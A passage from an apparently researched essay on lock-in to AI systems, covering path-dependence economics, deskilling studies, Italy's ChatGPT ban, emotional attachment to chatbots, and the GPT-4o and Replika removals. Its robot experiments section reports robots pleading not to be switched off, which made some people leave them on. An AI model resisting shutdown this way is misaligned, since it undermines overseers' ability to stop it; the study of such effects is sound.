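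Even if Dvorak is faster, the gain might not justify switching. A typist who spends 100 hours retraining and ends up 10% faster needs about 1,000 hours of typing to recover that time, or about 5,000 hours if the gain is 2%. These estimates favor Dvorak because they leave out the further practice needed to get beyond the old speed and the improvement that the same training would have brought on QWERTY. Puffert concludes that Liebowitz and Margolis were right that switching isn't worthwhile.

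He is less convinced by their account of how QWERTY won. They showed that it had capable rivals and that typists on other machines also won speed contests. But they did not answer David's point that typing teachers taught QWERTY first. They suggested that rival manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, but did not show that any did so in the years that mattered. David may therefore be right about how QWERTY won, even though his evidence that Dvorak was better was wrong.

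### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis thought that the argument had become confused because economists used "path dependence" for three different claims. They separated these by degree:

- First-degree path dependence means that an early choice shapes later ones but does no harm. A hospital picks one of two equally good products, and its staff get used to it.
- Second-degree path dependence means that the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. The hospital's product develops a fault that no test could have revealed when it was bought.
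- Third-degree path dependence means that people could have done better with what they knew, or could still do better now, after counting all the costs of changing. The hospital keeps a worse product even though a practical and worthwhile way to replace it exists.

They regard only the third degree as a market failure, and doubt that it happens often. If a better option is worth the cost of changing, somebody can usually make money by helping people change. Laboratory evidence supports their doubt. *Battle of the Keys*, a 2021 post on the blog Jane Takes On History, quotes a 2009 study by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, whose experiments found no cases of a market staying with an inferior product. But an experiment cannot easily reproduce years of training and reorganised work.

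The degree makes little difference, however, to someone deciding whether to switch off an AI system. Liebowitz and Margolis ask whether anyone made an avoidable mistake, but a system can be expensive to replace even if everyone chose well. If doctors had discovered in 1956 that QWERTY injured typists' hands and other keyboards did not, every typist would have needed about 100 hours of retraining to switch, even if QWERTY had been the fastest keyboard ever designed.

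Their examples show that lock-in has limits. Sony had the American market for home video recorders almost to itself for nearly two years with its Betamax format. The rival VHS format arrived in the summer of 1977 with tapes that recorded for four hours, and it was outselling Betamax within months. People left Betamax because VHS was better in a way they cared about. Puffert adds that network effects were still important later, when rental shops stocked more films for the format that more people owned, and this helps explain why Sony eventually gave up Betamax.

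Lock-in is better understood as making it harder, but not impossible, to stop using a system. People will still stop if they expect enough harm from continuing.

This holds for a user who can act alone. Britain's coal wagons are better evidence than QWERTY that people who can't act alone can be stuck with something worse. British railways carried coal in small, old-fashioned wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Scott, as summarised by Puffert, estimated that larger modern wagons owned by the railways would have cut their operating costs by about 56%. But collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, and a railway would have saved little until most of the old ones were gone. Regulation also required the railways either to carry the old wagons at set rates or to pay their owners substantial compensation. The wagons disappeared only after the government nationalised both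 the mines and the railways.

Another historian, Van Vleck, had defended the small wagons because they let customers take small deliveries and saved on road haulage. Scott found that few customers benefited from this. Puffert thinks the case may count as third-degree path dependence, although Scott did not work out whether changing the rules earlier would have cost more than it saved.

### Changing vendor and giving up AI

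A firm can be locked in to one company's AI model or to using AI at all. The economics above suggests that one kind of lock-in may grow as the other shrinks.

Lock-in to a vendor may be fairly weak. Leading models from different companies can often do the same work, and several companies accept requests in the same format, so a firm may be able to switch its software to a rival's model without rebuilding it. Liebowitz and Margolis's argument about owners also applies well here, because a company that wants a rival's customers can offer them discounts and free help with moving, then earn the money back later.

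Changing vendors still takes work. Prompts that suit one model may not suit another, and staff have to test a new model on their own tasks before they trust it. Vendors could also make leaving harder on purpose, for example by keeping a customer's saved instructions and past work in a format that rivals can't read.

Giving up AI altogether means undoing a different set of investments. For the hospital with the ranking software, the two compare roughly as follows:

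| What the hospital has built | If it changes vendor | If it stops using AI for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and settings | Staff revise and retest them | Staff replace them with a written protocol |
| Links to patient records | Engineers adapt them, or keep them if the formats match | Nurses look up and enter the information themselves |
| Safety certification | The new product needs its own | The manual procedure may need approval |
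| Staff training | Much of it carries over | Nurses have to learn or relearn ranking by hand |
| Jobs and shifts | They stay the same | The hospital recruits nurses and plans its shifts again |

The jobs and shifts are likely to be the most expensive part to change, whichever company supplies the software. Competition between vendors may even add to this expense, since cheaper and better models give the hospital reasons to reorganise more of its work.

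A small change to Arthur's model shows how vendors can keep competing while everyone becomes more dependent on AI. Suppose A and B are two AI models, again worth 10 and 8 to people who prefer A, and 8 and 10 to people who prefer B. A third option, working without AI, is worth 9 to everyone. Each adopter of either model adds 0.5 to the value of both, because the skills, software and ways of working developed around one can also be used with the other. These numbers are invented.

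| Earlier adopters of either model | Favourite model | Other model | No AI | Lost by changing model | Lost by giving up AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| 40 | 30 | 28 | 9 | 2 | 21 |

Each adoption helps models A and B equally, so neither ever drives out the other. Everyone keeps choosing their favourite, and would never lose more than 2 by changing to the other model. An observer who looked only at the competition between A and B would see a healthy market with no lock-in, even though the loss from giving up AI grows with every adopter.

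The model also suggests that people's response to losing a system depends on how many have already adopted AI. If the first adopter's favourite became unavailable, that person would go back to working without AI, which is worth 9, because the other system is worth only 8. Once three people have adopted either system, the other one is worth 9.5, so anyone who loses their favourite does better to switch to it. From then on, switching off one AI leads people to another, which may share the danger.

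As long as nothing goes wrong, the growing loss only reflects how useful AI has become, and people are dependent on it but not locked in. But suppose people then learn that both models carry a hidden expected harm of 15 to each user. Had the first adopter known this, the favourite model would have been worth −5 to them, and they would have worked without AI. After 40 adopters the model is still worth 15, so people keep using it even though nobody who knew about the harm would have adopted it first. An expected harm of just over 1 would have kept the first adopter away from AI, but after 40 adopters the harm has to exceed 21 before people give it up.

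The figures depend on the gains from further adoption never levelling off. Arthur pointed out that if these gains do level off, technologies may be able to share a market. Similarly, the loss from giving up AI would stop growing once new users no longer made it more useful to the others. The model also keeps the value of working without AI at 9, which is probably too optimistic, because that value may fall as people lose the skills they no longer practise.

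Puffert describes a comparable case in farming, studied by Cowan and Gunby. Farmers could spray chemical pesticides or use integrated pest management, which relies partly on insects that eat the pests. Pesticide drifting over from neighbouring fields often makes the second method impossible, so all the farms in an area have to adopt it together, and persuading them can take more effort than it is worth. A farmer in that position can presumably change pesticide suppliers whenever he likes, but he cannot stop depending on pesticide unless his neighbours do too.

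AI may work like this for a firm whose customers and suppliers organise themselves around it. If they all expect answers within minutes because their own systems reply that quickly, a firm that goes back to doing the work by hand loses business, however good its staff are. Expectations can have the same effect before the network exists. David noted that a system may win simply because buyers expect it to, and firms that expect every partner to use AI have a reason to reorganise early.

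The market remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis describe is also much weaker when a hospital wants to stop using AI altogether. A rival AI company profits when a hospital leaves its current vendor, so it has a reason to subsidise the switch, but few businesses profit when a hospital returns to manual work. A nursing agency might, if it could find enough nurses who still knew how to rank patients. Otherwise the hospital would have to pay for the change itself or find public money.

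A survey of how often firms change models would measure only lock-in to vendors, not lock-in to AI as such. A firm that changes models every month might still be unable to work for a day without AI, and a firm that has never changed might just be satisfied with its model. The Pentagon's replacement of Claude and policies of buying from several vendors also concern dependence on one supplier. To measure lock-in to AI, a researcher would need to know what it would cost a firm to do the task without AI, which the firm may not know until it tries.

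In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kim, Lee and colleagues argue that individuals, societies and nations are already becoming locked in to AI in general. They expect service failures or conflicts between states to make this lock-in much more dangerous, and they want people to prepare before the dependence becomes irreversible. Their scenarios show how lock-in could grow, but not how far it has gone. They put more weight on the loss of human skills than on networks or contracts, and researchers have begun to run experiments on that loss.

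## Losing the ability to work without the system

A hospital can't go back to ranking emergency patients by hand unless it has nurses who can do it quickly enough for the number of people arriving. It had those nurses when it bought the ranking software, but it may lose them over the next few years without deciding to.

### How a fallback disappears

Suppose n nurses on each shift can rank patients by hand, each of them ranks r patients an hour, and a patients arrive every hour. The hospital can manage without the software only if

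n × r ≥ a

When a hypothetical hospital installs software to rank patients, three nurses on each shift can do the job without it, at four patients an hour each, and ten patients arrive every hour. A few years later, only two nurses on each shift can do it, at three patients an hour each, and 15 patients arrive every hour. If the software stops, the queue grows by nine patients an hour and reaches 72 by the end of an eight-hour shift. The number of nurses who can rank patients, their speed and the number of arrivals can all change for ordinary reasons.

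Nurses become slower, and probably less accurate, because they stop practising. The lack of practice may affect only parts of a job. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) surveyed programmers about working with and without AI. They reported that with AI they searched documentation and forums much less, stepped through code with a debugger less often, talked problems through with colleagues less, and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. But they reported little or no change in how often they wrote original code or found and fixed bugs. This suggests that someone may fix bugs every day and still be out of practice at fixing them without AI, though the survey recorded only impressions and can't show that anyone became a worse programmer.

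The number of nurses who can do the work without the system falls when experienced staff retire or move away and the hospital sees no need to replace them. It also falls because new nurses never learn how. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior software developers, describes how this failure to learn can start. Most interviewees said that learning with AI tends to be shallower than learning by reading, research and trial and error.

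In 12 of the 13 accounts, junior developers no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something, which syntax to use or which library to choose. They still asked about business rules, project conventions and the overall design. A junior developer who gets good answers from AI loses little at first, but senior developers get less practice at teaching and may not find out what their juniors don't know.

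Manual procedures and records lapse too. The hospital stops printing its ranking forms, and nobody updates the written protocol when the rest of the department changes. Some of the procedure may never have been written down, because experienced nurses knew which patients needed a closer look. Once nurses stop recording their own rankings, the hospital has nothing to compare the software's rankings with.

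Workloads grow because the software lets staff handle more patients. If it ranks patients in seconds, the hospital can accept ambulances from a neighbouring town that has closed its emergency department. The hospital would then depend on the software even if every nurse kept their full skill. In the example, bringing back the third nurse and restoring everyone's old speed would let the shift rank 12 patients an hour, but 15 arrive.

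Some of these losses are much easier to reverse than others. The times below are rough estimates for the hospital, not measurements.

| What the hospital has lost | How it gets it back | How long this takes |
|---|---|---|
| Forms and protocols that someone kept on file | It prints them and briefs the staff | Days |
| Practice, among nurses who used to rank patients well | They work supervised shifts | Days to months |
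| A workload that people can handle | It sends patients elsewhere, or recruits | Days if other hospitals have room, years if not |
| Experienced nurses who have left | It persuades them to return | Months, if they are willing |
| Nurses who know how to rank by hand, when the newer staff never learned | Experienced nurses teach them | Months to years |
| Knowledge that nobody wrote down | Staff work it out again | Years |

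While a few experienced nurses remain, they can teach the others to work without the software. If they all leave before doing so, the hospital has to find teachers elsewhere, and it may find none if other hospitals adopted the same software when it did. The hospital also can't send its patients elsewhere if a fault in the software forces every hospital in the region to stop using it at the same time.

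A hospital that loses these skills may also become worse at noticing that it should stop using the software. The nurses would have ranked elderly patients with chest pain higher than the software did, which is how they spotted the error.

### What counts as deskilling

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through disuse after a machine takes over the task. To detect it, a researcher has to know how well people did the task before they had the machine.

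Suppose a nurse ranks 80% of patients correctly before her hospital adopts the software and 90% with its help. If she falls back to 80% after the hospital removes it, she has lost no skill. If she falls to 70%, she has been deskilled, because she is now worse than she was before the hospital adopted it. She might also refuse to work without the software, but that would show what she prefers, not how well she would do.

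People may do worse without an AI system they have been using even if their own skills haven't declined. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which workers did better with generative AI, but the improvement vanished once they worked alone. Wu and colleagues found this for tasks such as writing performance reviews, and Wiles and colleagues found it for consultants without technical training who did data science. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an exoskeleton. Someone who takes off an exoskeleton can lift less than they could while wearing it, but may be as strong as they were before they put it on.

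An organisation that has to stop using AI loses the improvement AI brought, whether or not its staff have lost any skill. Training can restore lost skills, but bringing staff back to their old standard won't replace the help AI gave with work they could never do as well on their own.

### Colonoscopies after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen as they work. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

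Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced this kind of AI. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The study covered 19 experienced doctors and 1,443 examinations, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of those after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

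The study makes the right comparison for deskilling, between the doctors' unaided work before and after AI arrived. But it was observational and had no group of doctors who never received AI. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have been falling for some other reason. The same review searched for direct evidence that clinicians lose skills after using AI and found only this study.

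A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), had a different result. It followed 13 doctors at three clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
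|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After the AI was removed, neither group differed significantly from its own starting point once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Six of the 13 doctors had a lower detection rate at the end than at the start, five had a higher one, and two had about the same rate.

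Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results may differ because of when they tested the doctors. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some of their examinations, so the habits it encouraged were recent. An earlier study found that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when AI is marking polyps, and a doctor might keep looking that way for a while after someone turns it off. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI. Their last set of examinations came, on average, four to six months after the set with AI, so any early dip could have disappeared or been hidden by averaging.

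If this explanation is right, a pause may hurt doctors' performance more than full withdrawal. Doctors would be at their worst during a weekend without the AI, but would have time to recover if the hospital left it off for months.

The Norwegian results are weaker evidence against deskilling than they may seem. AI did not measurably help the experienced doctors, who may have paid it little attention, and people are unlikely to lose a skill because of a tool they ignore. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. The trial's margin of error allows for a modest loss of skill among the experienced doctors, though probably not one as large as in Poland. The trial's outcome measure also relied on polyp size, which doctors judge by eye, rather than laboratory confirmation of adenomas.

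The doctors in both studies had learned colonoscopy without AI and then used it for a fairly short time. Neither study shows what happens after ten years of use, or to a doctor who has never worked without AI.

### People who learn with AI

Newcomers who learn a job with AI have no earlier performance to compare with, so researchers compare them with similar people who learned without it. If the AI group does worse, its members never learned part of the skill, rather than losing it. This gap in learning may matter more than deskilling to an employer who will need people able to work without the system in ten years.

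Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand mathematics students at a Turkish high school. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and some with only their usual books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by 48%, and the hint version raised them by 127%. In an exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Students who had used the hint version scored about the same as those who had practised without AI.

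The students who scored lower had completed their practice but learned less from it; they had not forgotten mathematics they knew before the trial. The result for the hint version suggests that the effect depends on how people use AI as well as on whether they have it.

Shen and Tamkin found something similar among working programmers. Shen did the research on a fellowship at Anthropic, where Tamkin works. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant capable of writing the whole solution, while the rest had only instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

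The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15% of the total. The paper, however, reports a 17% difference, and Anthropic gives the averages as 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group. The AI group was also not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes talking to the assistant.

The gap between the two groups was largest on questions about debugging. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the AI group, and had to fix those errors themselves. The gap is worrying for oversight because people who supervise AI-written code need to recognise when it is wrong.

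Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Four programmers who handed over all the coding finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%, about as well as the group without AI. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have been the more curious programmers.

The experiment lasted about an hour and covered one software library, which participants did not need to learn for their jobs. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents, which do more of the work unprompted, to have a larger effect than the chat assistant they tested.

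*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested how well 55 students remembered programs they had written with or without ChatGPT. Immediately afterwards, 85% of those without AI could accurately recall a line of their code, against 48% of those with it. At a later test, 41% of the AI group could not recall any line, against 4% of the others. The students without AI had also worked longer, 24 minutes on average rather than 16, which may explain some of the difference. Employers would still face the poorer recall, because people usually use AI to save time.

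It is hard to tell how far these effects extend beyond experiments. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that companies collect plenty of data on how people use AI at work, but these data mostly show people using skills they already have. Controlled studies can measure whether people are learning new skills, but not across whole professions. The paper warns that AI might erode learning at scale without our noticing, though it doesn't claim that this is already happening.

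### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 the Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the block in late April, after ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, responded to those concerns. Italian programmers complained online that they had lost an essential part of their daily routine, and two economists checked whether the programmers' work suffered.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They reported that the Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT, and then recovered.

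This large figure reflects a small absolute change in releases, which are finished versions of software that others can download. Programmers rarely publish them, and the chance that a user did so on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%. The fall was statistically significant only for users who listed an organisation on their profile. Broader measures of their coding activity showed no significant change.

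The economists later replaced this paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They used data on more than 36,000 people, added Spain, and compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it. They found no significant effect on output overall. Users who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later became slightly more productive, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. More experienced users closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests), but the evidence for this was fairly weak.

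The newer users may have improved because ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code and they were slow to notice the faults, or because it had been distracting them. Either way, losing an AI tool does not always make people less productive, even if they complain about it.

The ban was easy to get around with a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country. Italian searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day of the ban, and averaged about 21 points higher over the working week. Use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to a network that hides where users are, rose by about 9%. Many companies forbid such tools on their networks, so people probably used them mostly on private devices.

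Programmers could also switch to other AI tools without breaking any rules. GitHub Copilot, which is built for writing code, still worked, as did Claude and Google's Bard. The ban therefore led programmers to switch tools more than to give up AI. When Pentagon staff lost access to Claude in 2026, they too lost only one company's model.

We can't learn much about deskilling from the Italian evidence, because ChatGPT was only four months old then and few programmers could have forgotten how to work without it. The evidence is more useful for judging whether a withdrawal lasts. The authority had the legal power to block the service, but within a working day people were looking for ways to regain access.

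An outage is an even weaker test of whether people can manage without AI, because if a service fails for an afternoon, they can put off the work until it returns.

### Refusing to work without AI

People may be unwilling to give up AI even if they could work well without it. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, encountered this unwillingness while studying how much AI speeds up software developers. It pays developers to do their usual tasks and randomly decides whether they may use AI for each one.

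In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that this method no longer worked well. Many more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without it. METR therefore thought it was missing the developers and tasks that benefited most from AI, and that its estimate of the speed-up was probably too low.

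METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which would have deterred some developers anyway. Its post does not separate the two reasons precisely enough to show how many would have refused at the old rate.

Even developers who refuse only because they don't want to work without AI may not have lost any skill. They may just be avoiding a slower way of working, since METR believes that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. Most people with a washing machine would rather not wash their clothes by hand, although they could.

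People don't always know whether a tool makes them faster. In METR's first experiment, which used the AI tools of early 2025, experienced developers working on code they knew well took longer with AI than without it, yet believed it had sped them up. A developer's refusal to work without AI is therefore poor evidence of how much work an employer would lose by switching the AI off.

Shen and Tamkin had a similar problem while preparing their experiment. In their first pilot, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. In the second, they gave stricter warnings, and about 25% still did. They solved the problem by moving to another recruitment platform, where they could watch recordings of participants' screens. The people who broke the rule may only have wanted to finish quickly, but an employer who tells staff to stop using AI should expect some of them to keep using it.

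Staff's unwillingness to work without an AI system can by itself make the system harder to switch off. If skilled nurses would resign rather than return to ranking patients by hand, the hospital loses its fallback even though the nurses still know how to do it.

### Whether the loss matters

Kim and colleagues treat the loss of skill as a safety problem in its own right. They say AI safety research has focused on making systems produce the outputs people want and on regulating effects such as unemployment, and has neglected the danger of dependence itself.

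They argue that people who rely on AI too much lose skills, and with them the ability to function independently, so an interruption that would once have been an inconvenience becomes a serious harm. When this happens across a whole country, a failed or compromised AI service could bring down infrastructure that nobody remembers how to run without it. They call the whole process "AI lock-in". Their term is broader than the economists' "lock-in" because it covers the loss of skill and the resulting vulnerability as well as the difficulty of leaving.

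When a service fails, people have to manage without it. A service that has been tampered with, or has become dangerous in some other way, may still do most of its work well, so people have to choose to give it up. If they have lost the skills to work without it, they have a reason to keep using it.

The first step of this argument is the least certain. Experiments show fairly consistently that people can learn less when AI does the work for them, but the evidence that skilled workers lose existing skills comes largely from the Polish study, and the Norwegian study suggests that such losses may be temporary. The later steps depend less on deskilling than Kim and colleagues imply. A country could become just as vulnerable without anyone losing skills, if its experts retired and its workloads grew.

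One objection is that societies have given up many skills without coming to harm. Few people today can shoe a horse or do long division quickly, but cars and calculators proved reliable, and people spent the time they saved on something more useful. Keeping an old skill alive can also do harm. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI, so having them practise without it could mean that they miss polyps they would otherwise have found.

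This reply is right about most skills. It works for calculators because we can check their answers, one calculator's failure doesn't affect the others, and no company or government can turn them all off. Many AI systems run on a few companies' computers. Sienicki and Sienicki note that if essential institutions depend on shared models, their failures may become correlated. A company can also change its model, so a good record over the past three years may partly describe a system that no longer exists.

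A society can give up a skill and later decide it still needs it. The US Naval Academy, for example, stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars once satellite navigation had proved reliable, then brought the training back in 2015 because of worries about cyberattacks. The navy had become less sure that satellite navigation would always be available, even though it was as accurate as before.

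Even high reliability may not be enough for urgent work. A service that is available 99.9% of the time is unavailable for nearly nine hours a year. An advertising agency can wait that long for its copy, but an emergency department has to keep ranking patients during an outage. High reliability can also leave staff less prepared for an outage, because they get almost no practice working without the software. Staff at a hospital whose software failed every week would probably be better prepared.

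Whether a skill is safe to give up therefore depends on how often the machine fails, how long the work can wait, and how long the skill takes to recover. If the agency's staff forget how to write copy, they can relearn it while their clients wait. A patient with chest pain can't wait for the hospital to train new nurses, so the hospital has a much stronger reason to keep running drills and maintain its staff's skills, even if the software has never failed.

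## Emotional attachment and reluctance to switch off

People may also resist losing an AI system they could easily do without. Someone who has talked to the same chatbot every evening for a year may feel that switching it off would mean losing a friend, even if another chatbot would answer their questions just as well.

This distress belongs in the withdrawal cost because it is a real harm to the user, and it can be large even when the practical loss is small. Suppose a chatbot is worth 10 to its user and a rival is worth 9. A user who cares only about the answers loses 1 by changing to the rival and 10 by giving up chatbots. If parting with this chatbot would also cause distress worth 30, those losses rise to 31 and 40. These invented numbers show how attachment can remove most of the advantage of substitution. An attached user may not even want a better product, whereas a hospital may be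 glad to replace its software with one.

### Whether attachment comes before use

Much of the evidence concerns Replika, an app from the company Luka that gives each user an AI companion. Roughly half of its users treat the companion as a romantic partner. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) asked 120 users to imagine that various things had ceased to exist. On a 100-point scale, the users expected to be about as disappointed by losing Replika as by losing their favourite app (75 for each). But they expected to mourn Replika (64) more than a favourite brand (47) or anything else on the list except a pet (75).

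The users volunteered through Replika's official forums, so they were probably fonder of it than most users. They were also predicting their feelings rather than reporting them. Still, their answers suggest that people can be attached to an AI for more than its usefulness.

People may become attached because they use a companion a lot, or they may use it a lot because they were already lonely and looking for someone to talk to. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes a study by Skjuve and colleagues that followed 25 chatbot users for 12 weeks. Their relationships with the chatbots generally formed gradually as they kept talking, though people differed a good deal. This suggests that attachment follows use, but the sample was small. De Freitas and colleagues found that how often people used something was related to how much they expected to mourn it, but a single survey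 can't show which explanation is right.

Both accounts may be partly right. Many Replika users have few friends offline or are going through a hard time, such as a death in the family, so they may come to the app because they are lonely and then grow attached to it over months of conversation. If so, withdrawing a companion does more harm the longer someone has used it, even if the app never becomes more useful.

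### Switching off a robot that objects

Two laboratory experiments tested whether people hesitate to switch off a machine they have just encountered. In the first, reported in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), 49 people played the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with iCat, a small robot with a movable face. Some robots gave good suggestions and others bad ones. Some asked politely before making a suggestion, and others insisted that it was their turn.

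The instructions warned participants that switching off the robot would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter told them over a walkie-talkie to switch it off, the robot began pleading to stay on. As participants turned the dial, the robot's speech slowed, like that of the computer HAL in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

Every participant switched the robot off. Nobody forced them to, but the instructions had told them in advance that they would have to, so their obedience may reflect the experimental setting more than their attitude to the robot. The researchers could use the results of only 38 people, in groups of 8 or 11, so they urged caution.

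In the second experiment, reported in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) analysed data from 85 participants, nearly all students. Each spent about ten minutes planning a week and answering questions with Nao, a humanoid robot. For half of them the robot joked and talked about itself, and for the other half it kept to the task. The experimenter then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot begged about half the participants not to and said it was afraid of the dark.

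Of the 43 people whose robot objected, 13 left it on, compared with 1 of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. Those who did switch off an objecting robot waited 10.0 seconds on average, while those who switched off a silent one waited 4.7 seconds.

| Experiment | Robot's behaviour | Average hesitation |
|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues | Good suggestions, agreeable | 34.5 seconds |
| | Good suggestions, disagreeable | 15.3 seconds |
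| | Bad suggestions, agreeable | 17.7 seconds |
| | Bad suggestions, disagreeable | 11.8 seconds |
| Horstmann and colleagues | Chatty, objected | 6.2 seconds |
| | Chatty, silent | 5.1 seconds |
| | Task-focused, objected | 14.4 seconds |
| | Task-focused, silent | 4.3 seconds |

The two sets of times are not comparable. Bartneck's team timed people until they had turned the dial all the way, and the robot pleaded during that time. Horstmann's team timed people from the end of the robot's objection until they first pressed the button.

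The chatty robot did not make people significantly more likely to leave it on. People who liked the robot more felt more stress afterwards, but they did not hesitate longer. The robot's plea to be left on had a larger effect, especially when the robot had been businesslike until then, perhaps because the plea surprised people. Of the 14 people who left their robot on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six said they did not want to act against its will. These reasons are closer to moral concern than to attachment, since ten minutes is hardly long enough for attachment to form.

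We can't infer much from either experiment about someone who has used a chatbot for a year. Long use could make people far more reluctant, since they would be losing a history of conversations as well as a machine. But a robot that pleads aloud in the same room may be harder to refuse than text on a screen, and a user who had heard the plea every evening might stop noticing it. The participants also had no reason to switch the robot off, since leaving it on did no harm. A credible warning that it was dangerous would probably have persuaded more of them to do so.

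Chatbot users also can't usually shut the system down themselves. The experiments are more relevant to an operator or engineer who has to stop a system that is asking them not to. A 35-second delay would rarely matter in that situation, but it would matter if nearly a third of operators refused.

### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered Luka, the company that makes Replika companion chatbots, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could see sexual content on Replika. Luka strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a feature for paying subscribers, worldwide. Chatbots that had flirted with users now told them to change the subject. Some users said they were heartbroken, and moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

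De Freitas and colleagues examined 12,793 posts on Replika forums from January and February. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 after it, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. Posts mentioning a mental health problem rose from 4 (0.13% of posts) to 63 (0.65%), and posts mentioning a refund rose from 3 to 321. For nearly a month, the share of negative posts stayed above its earlier average on all but one day.

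*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on the moral standing of AI, cites the mental health figures as causal evidence, but De Freitas and colleagues say that this part of their work can't establish causation. People who were upset had more reason to post, and the forums may have attracted new users during the dispute. When the researchers read 100 of the posts about serious problems such as depression, they found 32 in which the writer blamed changes to Replika.

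To get causal evidence, researchers ran an experiment with 320 users of companion apps. About half imagined that an update had made their companion cold and uninterested, and the rest imagined that it had changed nothing. Among those who imagined a cold companion, the average mourning score was 50.6 out of 100 if they had no way to return to the old version, and 39.0 if they read that the company would let them return to it.

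Luka offered real users much the same thing in late March, seven weeks after the Italian order, when it let only people who had joined before February restore their old companions, including the erotic role-play. The authority had not demanded that Luka remove the feature worldwide, so restoring it did not necessarily defy the order, but Luka had still reversed much of its own withdrawal of the feature within two months.

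A company can easily let users restore a feature it removed if the feature turns out to be harmless. But letting the most attached users restore a dangerous feature puts the people who are probably most exposed to the danger back at risk.

### The two removals of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. In August 2025 the company replaced it with GPT-5, and most users lost access to the old model overnight. Thousands of people protested online within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o. A student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend."

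OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days, but only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described practical dependence, such as a business built around it. Similar feelings appeared outside the English-speaking world. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning and wanted to be able to choose the earlier model again.

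OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said it had earlier restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said it had since made newer models friendlier and more adjustable, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

That percentage understates how popular the model was with people who could choose it. Mint's *OpenAI accused of 'betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown* points out that free users had lost access the previous August. If one user in 20 was paying, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so even 0.1% is hundreds of thousands of people.

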